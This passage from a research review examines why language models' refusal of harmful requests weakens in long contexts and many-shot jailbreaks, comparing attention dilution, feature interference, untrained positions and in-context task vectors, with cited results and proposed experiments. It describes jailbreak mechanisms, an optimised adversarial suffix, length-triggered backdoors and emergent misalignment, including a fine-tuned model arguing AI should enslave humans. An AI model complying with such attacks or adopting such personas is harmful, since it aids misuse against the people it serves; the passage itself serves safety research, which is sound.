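Random interference should increase the spread of refusal readings without moving their average, so both harmful and harmless requests would sometimes be misclassified. Learning from examples should move the readings consistently in one direction as examples accumulate. Attention dilution would also move them in one direction, with readings for harmful requests falling towards those for harmless ones. This comparison requires readings taken before normalisation, because rescaling can turn a wider spread into a one-way fall.

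The published measurements mostly show changes in one direction. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, the refusal component fell for harmful requests and stayed roughly stable for harmless ones. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, activations for a fixed harmful request drifted further towards the harmless region as the number of shots increased. These results are averages, so they do not rule out that the spread also widened.

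Random interference between features should make safety classifiers raise more false alarms in every configuration as harmless filler lengthens the text. Chen and colleagues tested 15 guardrail configurations and found that the guardrails missed far more harmful passages in longer texts, but 11 configurations raised fewer false alarms on safe text. The other four all produced invalid outputs in the longest texts, which counted as false alarms.

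Success rates are also evidence against noise as the main cause. If a harmful request normally gives a reading above the threshold, symmetric noise can push it below at most half the time. Claude 2.0 answered well over half the requests in some of Anil and colleagues' categories, so something must have moved the average reading or the threshold, or bypassed refusal altogether.

Noise should likewise pull refusal rates towards 50% from above or below. The increase that Hadeliya and colleagues found in GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate would fit this, but Grok 4 Fast's rate fell well below 50%, while GPT-5's hardly changed.

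If interference is a cause, varied text should also weaken safety behavior more than repeated text does, because it activates more features. Kim and colleagues' longest prompts had this effect on Qwen2.5-7B, so interference could be part of the cause in that model. In Llama-3.1-70B, repeated text had the larger effect.

Model size provides less clear evidence. Larger models usually have wider residual streams, which should reduce interference if the number of active features stays the same, yet Anil and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to many-shot attacks. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) suggests that superposition may explain why larger models are better at remembering early items when later ones interfere. But in a many-shot prompt the examples come before the request, and size explained only 6% of the differences in how well models resisted interference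 from earlier items.

### Competition between similar items

Interference is easiest to demonstrate when a model has to pick one item from many similar ones. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models had to track the latest values of several keys. With input length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two keys to below 5% with 46. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) likewise attributes most of the decline in retrieval on longer inputs to competing items.

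Some of this competition takes place in the attention scores, before any features mix in the residual stream. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) models distractors as competing with the target for the highest score. If the scores vary randomly, adding distractors makes it more likely that one scores higher than the target. For normally distributed scores, the target's advantage over the average distractor must grow roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations to keep it above all $N$ distractors. That is about 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 distractors and 4.8 for 100,000.

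Attention heads are also narrower than the residual stream, so directions inside them overlap more. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compared models with the same number of parameters but different head widths. In 3-billion-parameter models, widening the heads from 128 to 512 dimensions raised the average retrieval score from 36 to 51. In smaller models, the part of the head that selects tokens benefited more from extra width than the part that carries their content. This is consistent with crowding in the attention scores, though Tokui and colleagues found that sharper attention did not fully explain the improvement.

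None of this applies easily to refusal. In a many-shot jailbreak, the earlier harmful requests are the text most easily confused with the final request. A model that confused them would still be processing a harmful request, so it would still have a reason to refuse.

### A direct test

No published experiment appears to test whether feature interference weakens refusal in long contexts. Gong (2026) ran the closest equivalent in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, testing 15 language models on a memory task. The models read a sequence of 24 letters and judged whether each one matched the letter $N$ places earlier. Gong asked whether errors occur because attention misses the right letter or because other letters corrupt the reading.

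When models missed a match, the attention heads most important for the task had usually attended to the right letter. They had attended elsewhere in only 7–16% of these cases. Gong then measured how interventions changed *sensitivity*, the gap between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread. Sharpening attention in the top three heads raised sensitivity by at most 0.05 in the median case. Removing half of the information about the other items' letters raised it by 0.60, with an improvement in 42 of 43 cases. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

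This is strong evidence for interference, but the sequences were short and the competing items were all letters, whose identities occupied only 19 dimensions. Unrelated features in a long text should overlap much less.

Gong also gives a formula that separates bias from noise. With slightly simplified notation, it can describe how well the refusal component distinguishes harmful from harmless requests:

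$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\,\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\,\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

$S$ is the gap due to the requests themselves, $\beta$ is the change in that gap due to the context, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the context's content that the experimenter removes. The context contributes a spread of $\sigma_D$, and everything else contributes $\sigma_z$. Random interference appears in $\sigma_D$, while a context that lowers the reading only for harmful requests makes $\beta$ negative. A shift that affects both kinds of request equally would leave the sensitivity unchanged, so researchers would also need to record the average reading for each kind.

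To estimate these quantities, researchers could place the same harmful and harmless requests after many different contexts of equal length, made of repeated text, varied prose or harmful exchanges. About 200 contexts of each kind would be enough to estimate the spread for a given request to within roughly 5%. Researchers could then identify the directions that encode the context's topics and remove half of that content from the context's tokens. As a control, they could do the same with a random subspace of the same size. They would have to keep the attention weights at their original values, because changing the content would otherwise also change how much attention the request gets.

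If removing the topics narrowed the spread and restored refusal, interference would be a cause. When removing topics from the harmful exchanges, the researchers should keep any directions that distinguish answered requests from refused ones, and remove those directions in a separate run. If refusal returned only in the separate run, the model would be responding to the demonstrated compliance, and the number of active features would matter little.

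## Positions that safety training did not cover

According to the position version of the weak-signal explanation, developers mostly use short conversations to teach models to refuse, so refusal becomes unreliable across distances that safety training never covered. Unlike attention dilution and feature interference, this explanation doesn't require competing text. It is plausible for long prompts in general but fits many-shot jailbreaks less well, because the final harmful request in those prompts comes right before the answer.

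### How transformers encode position

Attention does not account for word order by default. A head computes a score by comparing a *query*, a vector representing the information relevant to position $i$, with a *key*, a vector representing the information available at position $j$. Without positional information, the score would be the same wherever the two tokens stood.

Many open models solve this with *rotary position embeddings*, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The rotation acts on pairs of coordinates. If a pair turns by an angle $\theta$ per token, it contributes

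$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\phi + (i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

to the score, up to a constant factor. Here $|q|$ and $|k|$ are the lengths of the query and key within that pair, and $\phi$ is the angle between them before rotation. The positions enter only through the distance $i-j$, so moving both tokens 50,000 places further into the text leaves the score unchanged.

Different pairs turn at different speeds. In one common configuration, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. During training on texts of 8,000 tokens, the slowest pair therefore never turns more than about 53 degrees. At a distance of 128,000 tokens, it would make more than two full turns, and the scores could be meaningless.

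Developers usually extend a context window by slowing the rotations and then training briefly on longer texts. Dividing every position by 16, for example, gives tokens 128,000 positions apart the angles that tokens 8,000 positions apart had before. This also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, so YaRN and similar methods mainly slow the pairs that already rotate slowly and leave the fast ones almost unchanged.

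### Distance without competing text

The formula for attention dilution assumed that a request of $m$ tokens scores higher than the other $N$ tokens by a fixed advantage $\Delta$. Under the position version, the advantage depends on the distance $D$ between the request and the token that attends to it:

$$A = \frac{m\,e^{\Delta(D)}}{m\,e^{\Delta(D)} + N}$$

An unfamiliar distance lowers the request's share $A$ by reducing its advantage $\Delta(D)$, even if $N$ stays the same, whereas dilution lowers $A$ by raising $N$. Suppose a 30-token request has an advantage of 4 over 1,000 other tokens and so receives 62% of a head's attention. If the advantage fell to 2 at an unfamiliar distance, the share would drop to 18% without any added text.

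A gap in safety training should also affect a model's refusals more than its abilities. Pretraining on long texts teaches the model to find and use distant information, so it should still understand a distant request. If the model loses track of the request, the problem is not specific to safety training.

In a many-shot jailbreak, $D$ is small for the final request no matter how many examples come before it. With rotary embeddings, the request is as close to the answer as in a short chat, and only the system prompt, the start-of-sequence token and the earlier examples move further away. So the position version can explain the attack only if refusal depends on one of those, or if the model has learned to refuse only when a conversation seems short.

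Models have information about the length of their input. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich et al., 2026) studied hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input passes a certain length. In a version of Google's Gemma 3 4B without any such behaviour, a simple classifier could easily tell long inputs from short ones using the early layers. The signal was weaker by layer 34, but a randomly chosen long input still scored higher than a short one 90% of the time. Refusal could in principle depend on this signal, although nothing in the experiment suggests that it does.

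### How long the training examples are

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta extended the context window of its largest Llama 3 model from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 late in pretraining, in six stages that used about 800 billion tokens. At each stage, Meta checked that the model had recovered its scores on short tasks and could find a planted fact in a text of the new length, but neither check tested whether the model refused harmful requests.

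The fine-tuning examples that followed averaged 846 tokens. Long-context examples averaged about 38,000 tokens but made up 0.11% of the examples. They supplied about 5% of all tokens but only 0.3% of the tokens in final responses. Meta designed these long examples to teach question answering, summarisation and reasoning about code. The preference data averaged 1,042 tokens, and Meta used only short examples for direct preference optimisation.

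Meta's experiments give mixed evidence on whether training on short conversations changes how a model behaves in long ones. Fine-tuning only on short examples significantly damaged the long-context abilities that the model had gained in pretraining. Using only short preference data did not, and Meta thinks this may be because preference optimisation took fewer steps.

These averages do not show how long the safety examples were. Meta also trained the models to behave safely after a series of unsafe demonstrations, but it gives no lengths for that data either. It reports that this training neutralised even 256-shot attacks, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. Its published safety results focus on the 405-billion-parameter model, whereas the 64-shot attacks that later succeeded were on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Those attacks may have succeeded because the training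 missed some lengths, or because it worked less well on a small model or against different examples.

### Long documents and safety

Two benchmarks, both called *LongSafety*, test safety in long contexts. In one, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with documents averaging 5,424 words. They tested each instruction once before its document and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. For comparison, they also gave the models each instruction alone.

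That scoring rule lowers the long-context results even if the document has no effect. If a model answers safely with probability $p$ each time and the two answers are independent, both are safe with probability $p^2$, which is shown in the last column. The actual reduction from the rule should be smaller than the drop from $p$ to $p^2$, because two answers to the same instruction tend to agree.

| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document | Expected from scoring alone |
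|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The scoring rule could account for most of the drop in Llama-3.1-70B but not for the much larger one in Llama-3.1-8B. Besides length, the documents' relevance could also have contributed, because the annotators chose documents on the same sensitive topic as the instruction, and Lu and colleagues found that relevant documents made the models less safe. Some instructions also ask for a summary or a rewrite, and a model can hardly produce a harmful one without a document to work from.

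The average document is about 7,000 tokens long, which would fit in Llama 3's original 8,000-token window. Positions unseen in pretraining therefore cannot explain the typical failure, though 7,000 tokens is still far longer than the average fine-tuning example. When Lu and colleagues varied the length, Llama 3.1 became steadily less safe, but GPT-4o lost most of its safety at short lengths and then changed little. Positions that safety training did not cover cannot easily explain that early drop.

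### Training at one length and testing at another

If long-context jailbreaks work because safety training did not cover long inputs, safety training on long examples should help much more than the same training on short ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this in *LongSafety*. They built 17,000 safety examples averaging about 41,000 tokens, then made a short version with the same questions and answers but without the long contexts. They fine-tuned models on one version or the other, mixed in equal parts with general long-context data, and limited all training texts to 32,000 tokens.

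The table shows how often the models chose the safe response on a multiple-choice test with long contexts. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are existing collections of short safety data. Every row except the first also includes the general long-context data.

| Safety data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
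| New examples, without long contexts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| New examples, with long contexts | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The short version produced 64% of the full improvement in Llama and 62% in Qwen. Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data and general long-context data are not enough, but the results show that much of what a model learns from short safety examples can carry over to long inputs. The kind of example mattered at least as much as its length, since the new short examples helped far more than HH-RLHF.

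The remaining gap of four to five points is consistent with the position version. With about 1,000 test questions, that gap is roughly two standard errors for each model. However, the long contexts often contained harmful or misleading material, so removing them changed the content of the training data as well as its length. Padding the short examples with neutral text would have been a better comparison. Choosing a safe option from a list is also easier than refusing in an open-ended answer.

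Huang and colleagues found that safety training at lengths of up to 32,000 tokens also improved models' scores at 64,000 and 128,000. Qwen2.5-7B gained 15 points at both lengths, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.4 points at 64,000 and 1.4 at 128,000. The test cases average only about 42,000 tokens, however, so these gains may not show that safety training generalises to greater lengths. At 32,000 tokens, Huang and colleagues had shortened any case that was too long. If the two longer settings were also only upper limits, many cases would have been identical in both, which would explain why no model without this training changed by more than 0.6 points between them.

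Anil and colleagues ran a similar test with many-shot jailbreaks, training models to answer harmlessly after up to 10 shots and then attacking them with up to 30. Training raised the intercept of the power law but left its slope largely unchanged, so additional shots kept making harmful answers more likely. If the only problem were lengths missing from training, the attack should have stayed ineffective up to about 10 shots and become more effective only after that. The results therefore fit continued in-context learning better than a failure of refusal past a certain length.

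### Distance in agents and reasoning models

Moving a request within the same long text changes its distance from the answer but not the amount of competing text. Distance could explain why agents did worse with padding after the task than before it, and why Llama-3.1-8B refused less when the request came first. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training rarely teaches models to attend across such long distances, but they did not test this. A general preference for recent text would produce both results even if safety training had covered every position.

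Agents do not consistently refuse less at unfamiliar lengths either. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose context window is 128,000 tokens, refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens of random padding, but suddenly refused more close to its limit. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals had risen at 200,000 tokens but fell again at 800,000, while its performance kept getting worse. If refusal were a learned behaviour that faded with distance, these models should have complied more as the padding grew, at least while they could still follow the task.

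Refusal can also hold up well in a long context. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model were safe in every case where the text stated the harmful goal outright, but less reliable when they had to piece it together. The two versions also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests on a separate test, compared with 1.6% for the original model, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Still, the difference between stated and inferred goals suggests that recognising the goal was harder for them than refusing it.

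### A suffix that depends on its position

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of an attack, rather than a refusal, seemed to depend on position. They added a short string, optimised to make models comply with a harmful request, to many-shot prompts. The string made harmful answers much more likely when there were no examples, but it lost most of its effect as the number of shots grew. They suspected that it worked only at the position for which they had optimised it.

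They then optimised another string with ten shots already in the prompt. Its effect did not depend strongly on the number of shots, which they tested up to 30. If a string optimised at one position can fail at others, refusal learned at a narrow range of prompt lengths might also fail at other lengths.

The comparison is flawed because Anil and colleagues added the original string to every example but the new one only to the final request. The repeated string may have lost its effect because it became part of the pattern in the examples. The analogy with safety training is also weak, because developers train refusal on conversations of many lengths. Refusal should therefore depend less on position than the effect of a string optimised for a single prompt format.

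### Changing positions without adding text

The most direct test would change the position numbers that the model receives and leave the text alone. With $t$ for a token's place in the prompt and $t_r$ for the last token of the harmful request, a researcher could set

$$p_t = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } t \le t_r \\ t + G & \text{if } t > t_r \end{cases}$$

With $G = 50{,}000$, the request would appear to be 50,000 tokens away from the answer, even though nothing lies between them. The position version predicts fewer refusals. Dilution and in-context learning both predict no change, because the prompt contains no new text and no examples. Adding the same gap after harmless requests would test whether the model can still answer normally. It might not, since no training text contains such a jump.

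For many-shot prompts, the reverse test would be more useful. Researchers could give every example the same range of position numbers, prevent the examples from attending to one another, and place the final request right after that range. A prompt with 256 shots would then span no greater distance than a prompt with one. If the attack still worked, long distances could not be the cause. If it failed, they would need to check that the model could still learn a harmless task from examples arranged this way.

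Wen and colleagues ran a test of this kind, but on a text classifier they had trained to give a certain label to inputs of 90 tokens or more. Inputs of 30 to 60 tokens received that label 24% of the time, about as often as it was correct. Adding 40 or 80 to every position number changed nothing, as expected with rotary embeddings. Doubling the distance between neighbouring tokens raised the rate to 82%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Padding that the model could not attend to had no effect.

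A model's behaviour can therefore depend on distance even when the text is the same. But Wen and colleagues' training explicitly linked the label to length, whereas ordinary safety training at most omits some lengths. Rotations also change smoothly with distance, so refusal learned at 1,000 tokens should carry over to 1,100 and weaken only gradually beyond that.

No one appears to have published such a test on refusal, or a comparison of how reliably a model refuses before and after its developer extends the context window. Developers could make that comparison most easily, by applying the same safety training to the short-window and long-window versions of a model and testing both on prompts that fit in both windows.

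### Attacks within familiar lengths

Many attacks succeed with prompts too short for unfamiliar positions to explain the result. Llama 2 70B can process only 4,096 tokens, yet it adopted psychopathic answers to yes-or-no questions. Ackerman and Panickssery's attacks on Llama-3.1-8B also worked within about the length of Llama 3's original context window. These prompts are still longer than the average fine-tuning example, so their success is stronger evidence against gaps in pretraining than against gaps in safety training. Ma and colleagues' attack on GLM-4-9B is a clearer case because it worked about as well with 8 shots as with 128.

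Unfamiliar positions are a more plausible cause of failures near the limit of a context window, where *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reports a sudden rise in attack success for some models. They explain less convincingly why guardrails still missed some harmful text when Chen and colleagues filled long inputs with copies of it. One copy was always near the end of the input, at a familiar distance from where the guardrail gives its verdict, so the guardrails must have failed to act on nearby harmful text.

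## How examples become a task representation

If the in-context learning explanation is right, examples of harmful compliance affect a model in much the same way as examples of translation. For harmless tasks, researchers have traced in-context learning to particular attention heads and extracted vectors that make a model perform a demonstrated task with no examples in its prompt. Nobody appears to have extracted such a vector from a many-shot jailbreak, so the evidence that one exists is indirect.

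### Copying with induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces this behaviour to a pair of heads in different layers. It also argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in both small and large models.

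Induction heads could help a many-shot jailbreak by copying. If every demonstrated answer opens with the same compliant phrase, these heads would make the final answer more likely to open with it too. But a model can copy an opening without complying. When Dai and Patel tested fixed opening strings, Llama-3.1-8B began 86.9% of its refusals with a neutral string. It even began 51.5% of its refusals with a string that promised to help. Gemma-4-31B used that string in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. Copying alone therefore can't determine whether a model complies.

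### One vector for a whole task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model compresses its examples into a single vector and then works from that vector alone. Their prompts listed pairs such as a country and its capital, joined by an arrow, and ended with a new country and an arrow. If $S$ is the set of examples and $x$ the new input, their hypothesis was that

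$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

where $T$ is the ordinary model, $\theta(S)$ is the *task vector*, and $f$ is the same model working from the vector instead of the examples.

To extract the vector, they ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy input and recorded the residual stream at the final arrow in a chosen middle layer. The dummy input kept information about the real input out of the vector. They then ran the model on the real input and an arrow, with no examples, and overwrote the residual stream at the arrow with the recorded vector. The later layers could therefore get information about the task only from that vector.

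Hendel and colleagues tested this on 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

They also left the examples in the prompt and inserted the vector for a different task. With examples that mapped each letter to the next one in the alphabet and a vector for capitalisation, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers relied mostly on the vector, even when they could have attended to the examples.

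If harmful examples worked through a single vector, overwriting that vector at a middle layer should cancel most of their effect. But Hendel and colleagues studied tasks with one-token answers and cautioned that more complex tasks may need more than one vector. An answer to a harmful request is usually much longer, and the examples also have to counteract the model's training to refuse.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

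Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified the attention heads that carry this information. For each task $t$, they ran the model on prompts with correct examples and averaged the output of every head $j$ at the last token, which gives $\bar a_j^{\,t}$. They then made uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer demonstrated a rule. Finally, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replaced the output of one head with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

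$$\text{effect}(j) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_j := \bar a_j^{\,t}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

A head with a large effect supplies information that the shuffled examples lack. Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over tasks and kept the strongest heads, which in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, meant 10 out of 448. The *function vector* is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$

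where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. They added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, and scored how often the model gave the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
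| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. On five sentence templates about a word's meaning, GPT-J produced the antonym 46–68% of the time with the antonym vector and less than 3% of the time without it.

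The effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers. This suggests that the vector triggers later computations that produce the answer, rather than producing it directly. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) supports this idea with an experiment in which Gemma 2 2B had to continue sequences whose third item repeats the first. When the prompt contained no examples, adding a function vector at 25 times its natural strength raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Accuracy fell to 13% when the researchers also switched off nine heads that read out the rule. A model can therefore contain a vector for a behaviour without showing the behaviour, which might be what happens when a safety-trained model is given harmful examples and still refuses.

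### Which heads matter most

Both kinds of head could account for in-context learning, so *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt gave each head an induction score and a function-vector score, then compared the top 2% of heads on each. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

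However, heads' induction and function-vector scores were correlated, so removing the top induction heads also removed some heads that partly carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed heads of one kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it sharply, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size.

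The result was different for a second measure that researchers also call in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more, although the difference shrank in larger models. This weakens the argument from power laws, because prediction of ordinary text and accuracy on demonstrated tasks can both improve along a power law while depending on different heads. A similar curve for jailbreaks therefore does not show which heads are responsible.

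Yin and Steinhardt also tracked attention heads through training. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and the reverse never happened. They speculate that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism.

### How examples combine, and where one vector fails

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that the function vector for a prompt with $n$ examples is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the individual examples:

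$$v_n \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector from example $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The heads attend more to examples that reveal the task unambiguously, which makes the combined vector more effective. The toy model of the power law, in which one head averages all the shots, is the special case where every weight equals $1/n$.

Averaging the examples with equal weights would not fit jailbreaks, at least in some models, because the order of the examples affects compliance. Dai and Patel gave models 32 harmful and 32 harmless exchanges in different orders. Moving the harmful ones from the beginning to the end raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. If harmful examples combine into a vector, the later ones must have larger weights or produce different vectors.

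Some heads also oppose the demonstrated task. In three Pythia models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six settings, though the tasks were synthetic. Large contributions of opposite sign can add up to a small total effect, so a search for a compliance vector should also record the heads that oppose compliance.

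A single vector can't capture every task. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a task vector behaves like a linear combination of the examples. Suppose it acts like one combined example with input $\bar x$ and output $\bar y$. A simple linear attention layer would then respond to a new input $x$ with

$$\hat y = \bar y\,(\bar x \cdot x)$$

which always points along $\bar y$, whatever the input. A task whose outputs vary in several independent directions does not fit. One example is a bijection task, where the model has to apply a mapping in either direction.

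One vector might carry a simple rule such as "comply with whatever the user asks", but it may be a poor fit for a rule that depends on the request, such as "comply with requests about discrimination but refuse the rest". *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that a model may also encode a task only weakly or spread it over several places. The number of examples is probably not an obstacle, because *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) extracted task vectors from prompts with 60 examples.

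### Speaker labels that change their meaning

The best evidence that examples change a model's internal representations in a chat format is an experiment by Anil and colleagues that used unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", as speaker labels. Within a few exchanges, the model's representations of these labels came to resemble those of the roles they stood for. To measure this, they computed a user-to-assistant direction, which is the average difference between the residual stream at the assistant label and at the user label over 1,000 conversations. They then measured each new label's cosine similarity with this direction at layer 27 of 60, in 100 other conversations.

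The ordinary labels hardly changed over a conversation. Anil and colleagues also deleted the first user message, so that the conversation opened with the assistant. The new labels were reversed at first, as if the model treated the first speaker as the user, and then switched to the correct roles.

For attacks that use unfamiliar labels to work, the model must first work out who is speaking. This is not evidence of a compliance vector, because an assistant's role is different from its willingness to answer harmful requests. Anil and colleagues also did not intervene on the direction, so the experiment does not show that the change affects behaviour.

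Other representations can change just as fast. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found directions in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers, and ethical from unethical ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The separation reversed along both directions, so the model represented false answers as factual.

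Perhaps these directions tracked which answer the model expected to give, rather than what was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new factuality direction that stayed correct on opposite day. They replayed conversations in which a model claimed to be conscious or to be a god. The representations of answers to basic science questions stayed the same, but those of answers about the conversation's subject flipped. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect, which fits the idea that the model takes on a role suggested by the conversation.

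### Combining examples with steering

Bigelow and colleagues came closer to finding a vector for harmful behaviour. They used questions that test for psychopathy, narcissism and similar traits to extract a *steering vector* for each trait, with the same subtraction of averages that yields the refusal direction. The answer that matched the trait was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so the vector could not work simply by making the model agree.

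Adding the vector with strength $m$ after $N$ examples changed the log-odds of the trait-matching answer roughly as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{match})}{P(\text{no match})} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the model's starting tendency, $a$ is the effect of the vector per unit of strength, and the last term is the evidence from the examples. The two odds are equal when the number of examples is

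$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the earlier worked example, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.87$, the tipping point came at 63 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would lower it to 32, and steering that subtracts 2 would raise it to 105. In the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and observed tipping points had a correlation of 0.97.

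Bigelow and colleagues conclude that steering changes the model's prior, while examples supply evidence about the same underlying concept. The formula fits that account, but it does not show that the examples act through the steering vector. Two separate mechanisms would also add up in this way if each contributed to the final choice independently. To check for a shared mechanism, one could measure the component of the residual stream along the steering vector as examples accumulate. With the same units as $m$, it should rise by

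$$\frac{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}}{a}$$

if the examples work entirely through that direction.

In a side result, Bigelow and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples were weaker than those from a single question, when the vectors had the same length. This is hard to reconcile with a vector that builds up over examples, and they have no explanation for it. Perhaps the longer prompts add other information to the vector, so that less of it points towards the trait. Steering also worked in only one or a few layers, and had no clear effect on some models.

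*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted a persona vector for an evil character from contrasting character descriptions, without using demonstrated answers. Such work shows that models can represent harmful personas, but not that many-shot prompts activate them. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) studied a jailbreak other than many-shot and found that switching off some attention heads made it more successful, while switching off others made it less so.

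### A topic, a persona or a habit of answering

A model could learn from a many-shot prompt to answer every question, to answer harmful questions on a particular topic, or to take on the persona of an assistant with bad values, and each of these lessons would generalise differently.

| What the model learns | Harmful requests on new topics | Unrelated questions about values |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | More compliance | No change |
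| Answer harmful questions on one topic | No change | No change |
| Act as a harmful persona | More compliance | Worse answers |

A habit of answering every question is the least likely of the three possibilities in finished models. If models learned that habit, harmless examples would work as well as harmful ones, and Dai and Patel rejected that in all four models they tested. Topic-specific learning would explain why examples of discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 help with deception, but not why a diverse set without any deception examples did.

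It is well documented that models can learn broad behavior from narrow fine-tuning examples. *Emergent Misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4o that was fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. A follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that learning to be harmful in general was a more stable and efficient solution than learning to be harmful only on the training task.

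Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace, as questions and answers (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. On five unrelated questions about subjects such as gender roles and ruling the world, its average score for good values fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from 91 to 74.

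The model must have inferred a persona from the facts and then answered in character. A handful of short facts adds too little text for length to explain the change, and none of the examples demonstrated a harmful answer. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned models on lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, but in context these lists produced almost no such change, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that in-context learning needs a coherent persona that the model has already learned from its training data.

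The persona could also depend on formatting. When the Hitler facts were tagged and mixed with untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant, the model adopted the persona for nearly all tagged questions and stayed closer to normal on untagged ones. Tagging the assistant's answers instead reversed the pattern. So a model can learn a condition for adopting a persona along with the persona itself, which may be more than a single fixed vector can represent.

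None of this tests refusal. A model that stays in character when asked about its values might still refuse a dangerous request, and a many-shot prompt gives the model no famous person to imitate. The prompt might instead teach a fourth lesson, "this assistant answers harmful requests", which would also spread across topics but leave the assistant's other values unchanged. Researchers could distinguish this lesson from a persona by asking the model harmless questions about its values after a successful many-shot prompt.

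### Extracting a vector from harmful examples

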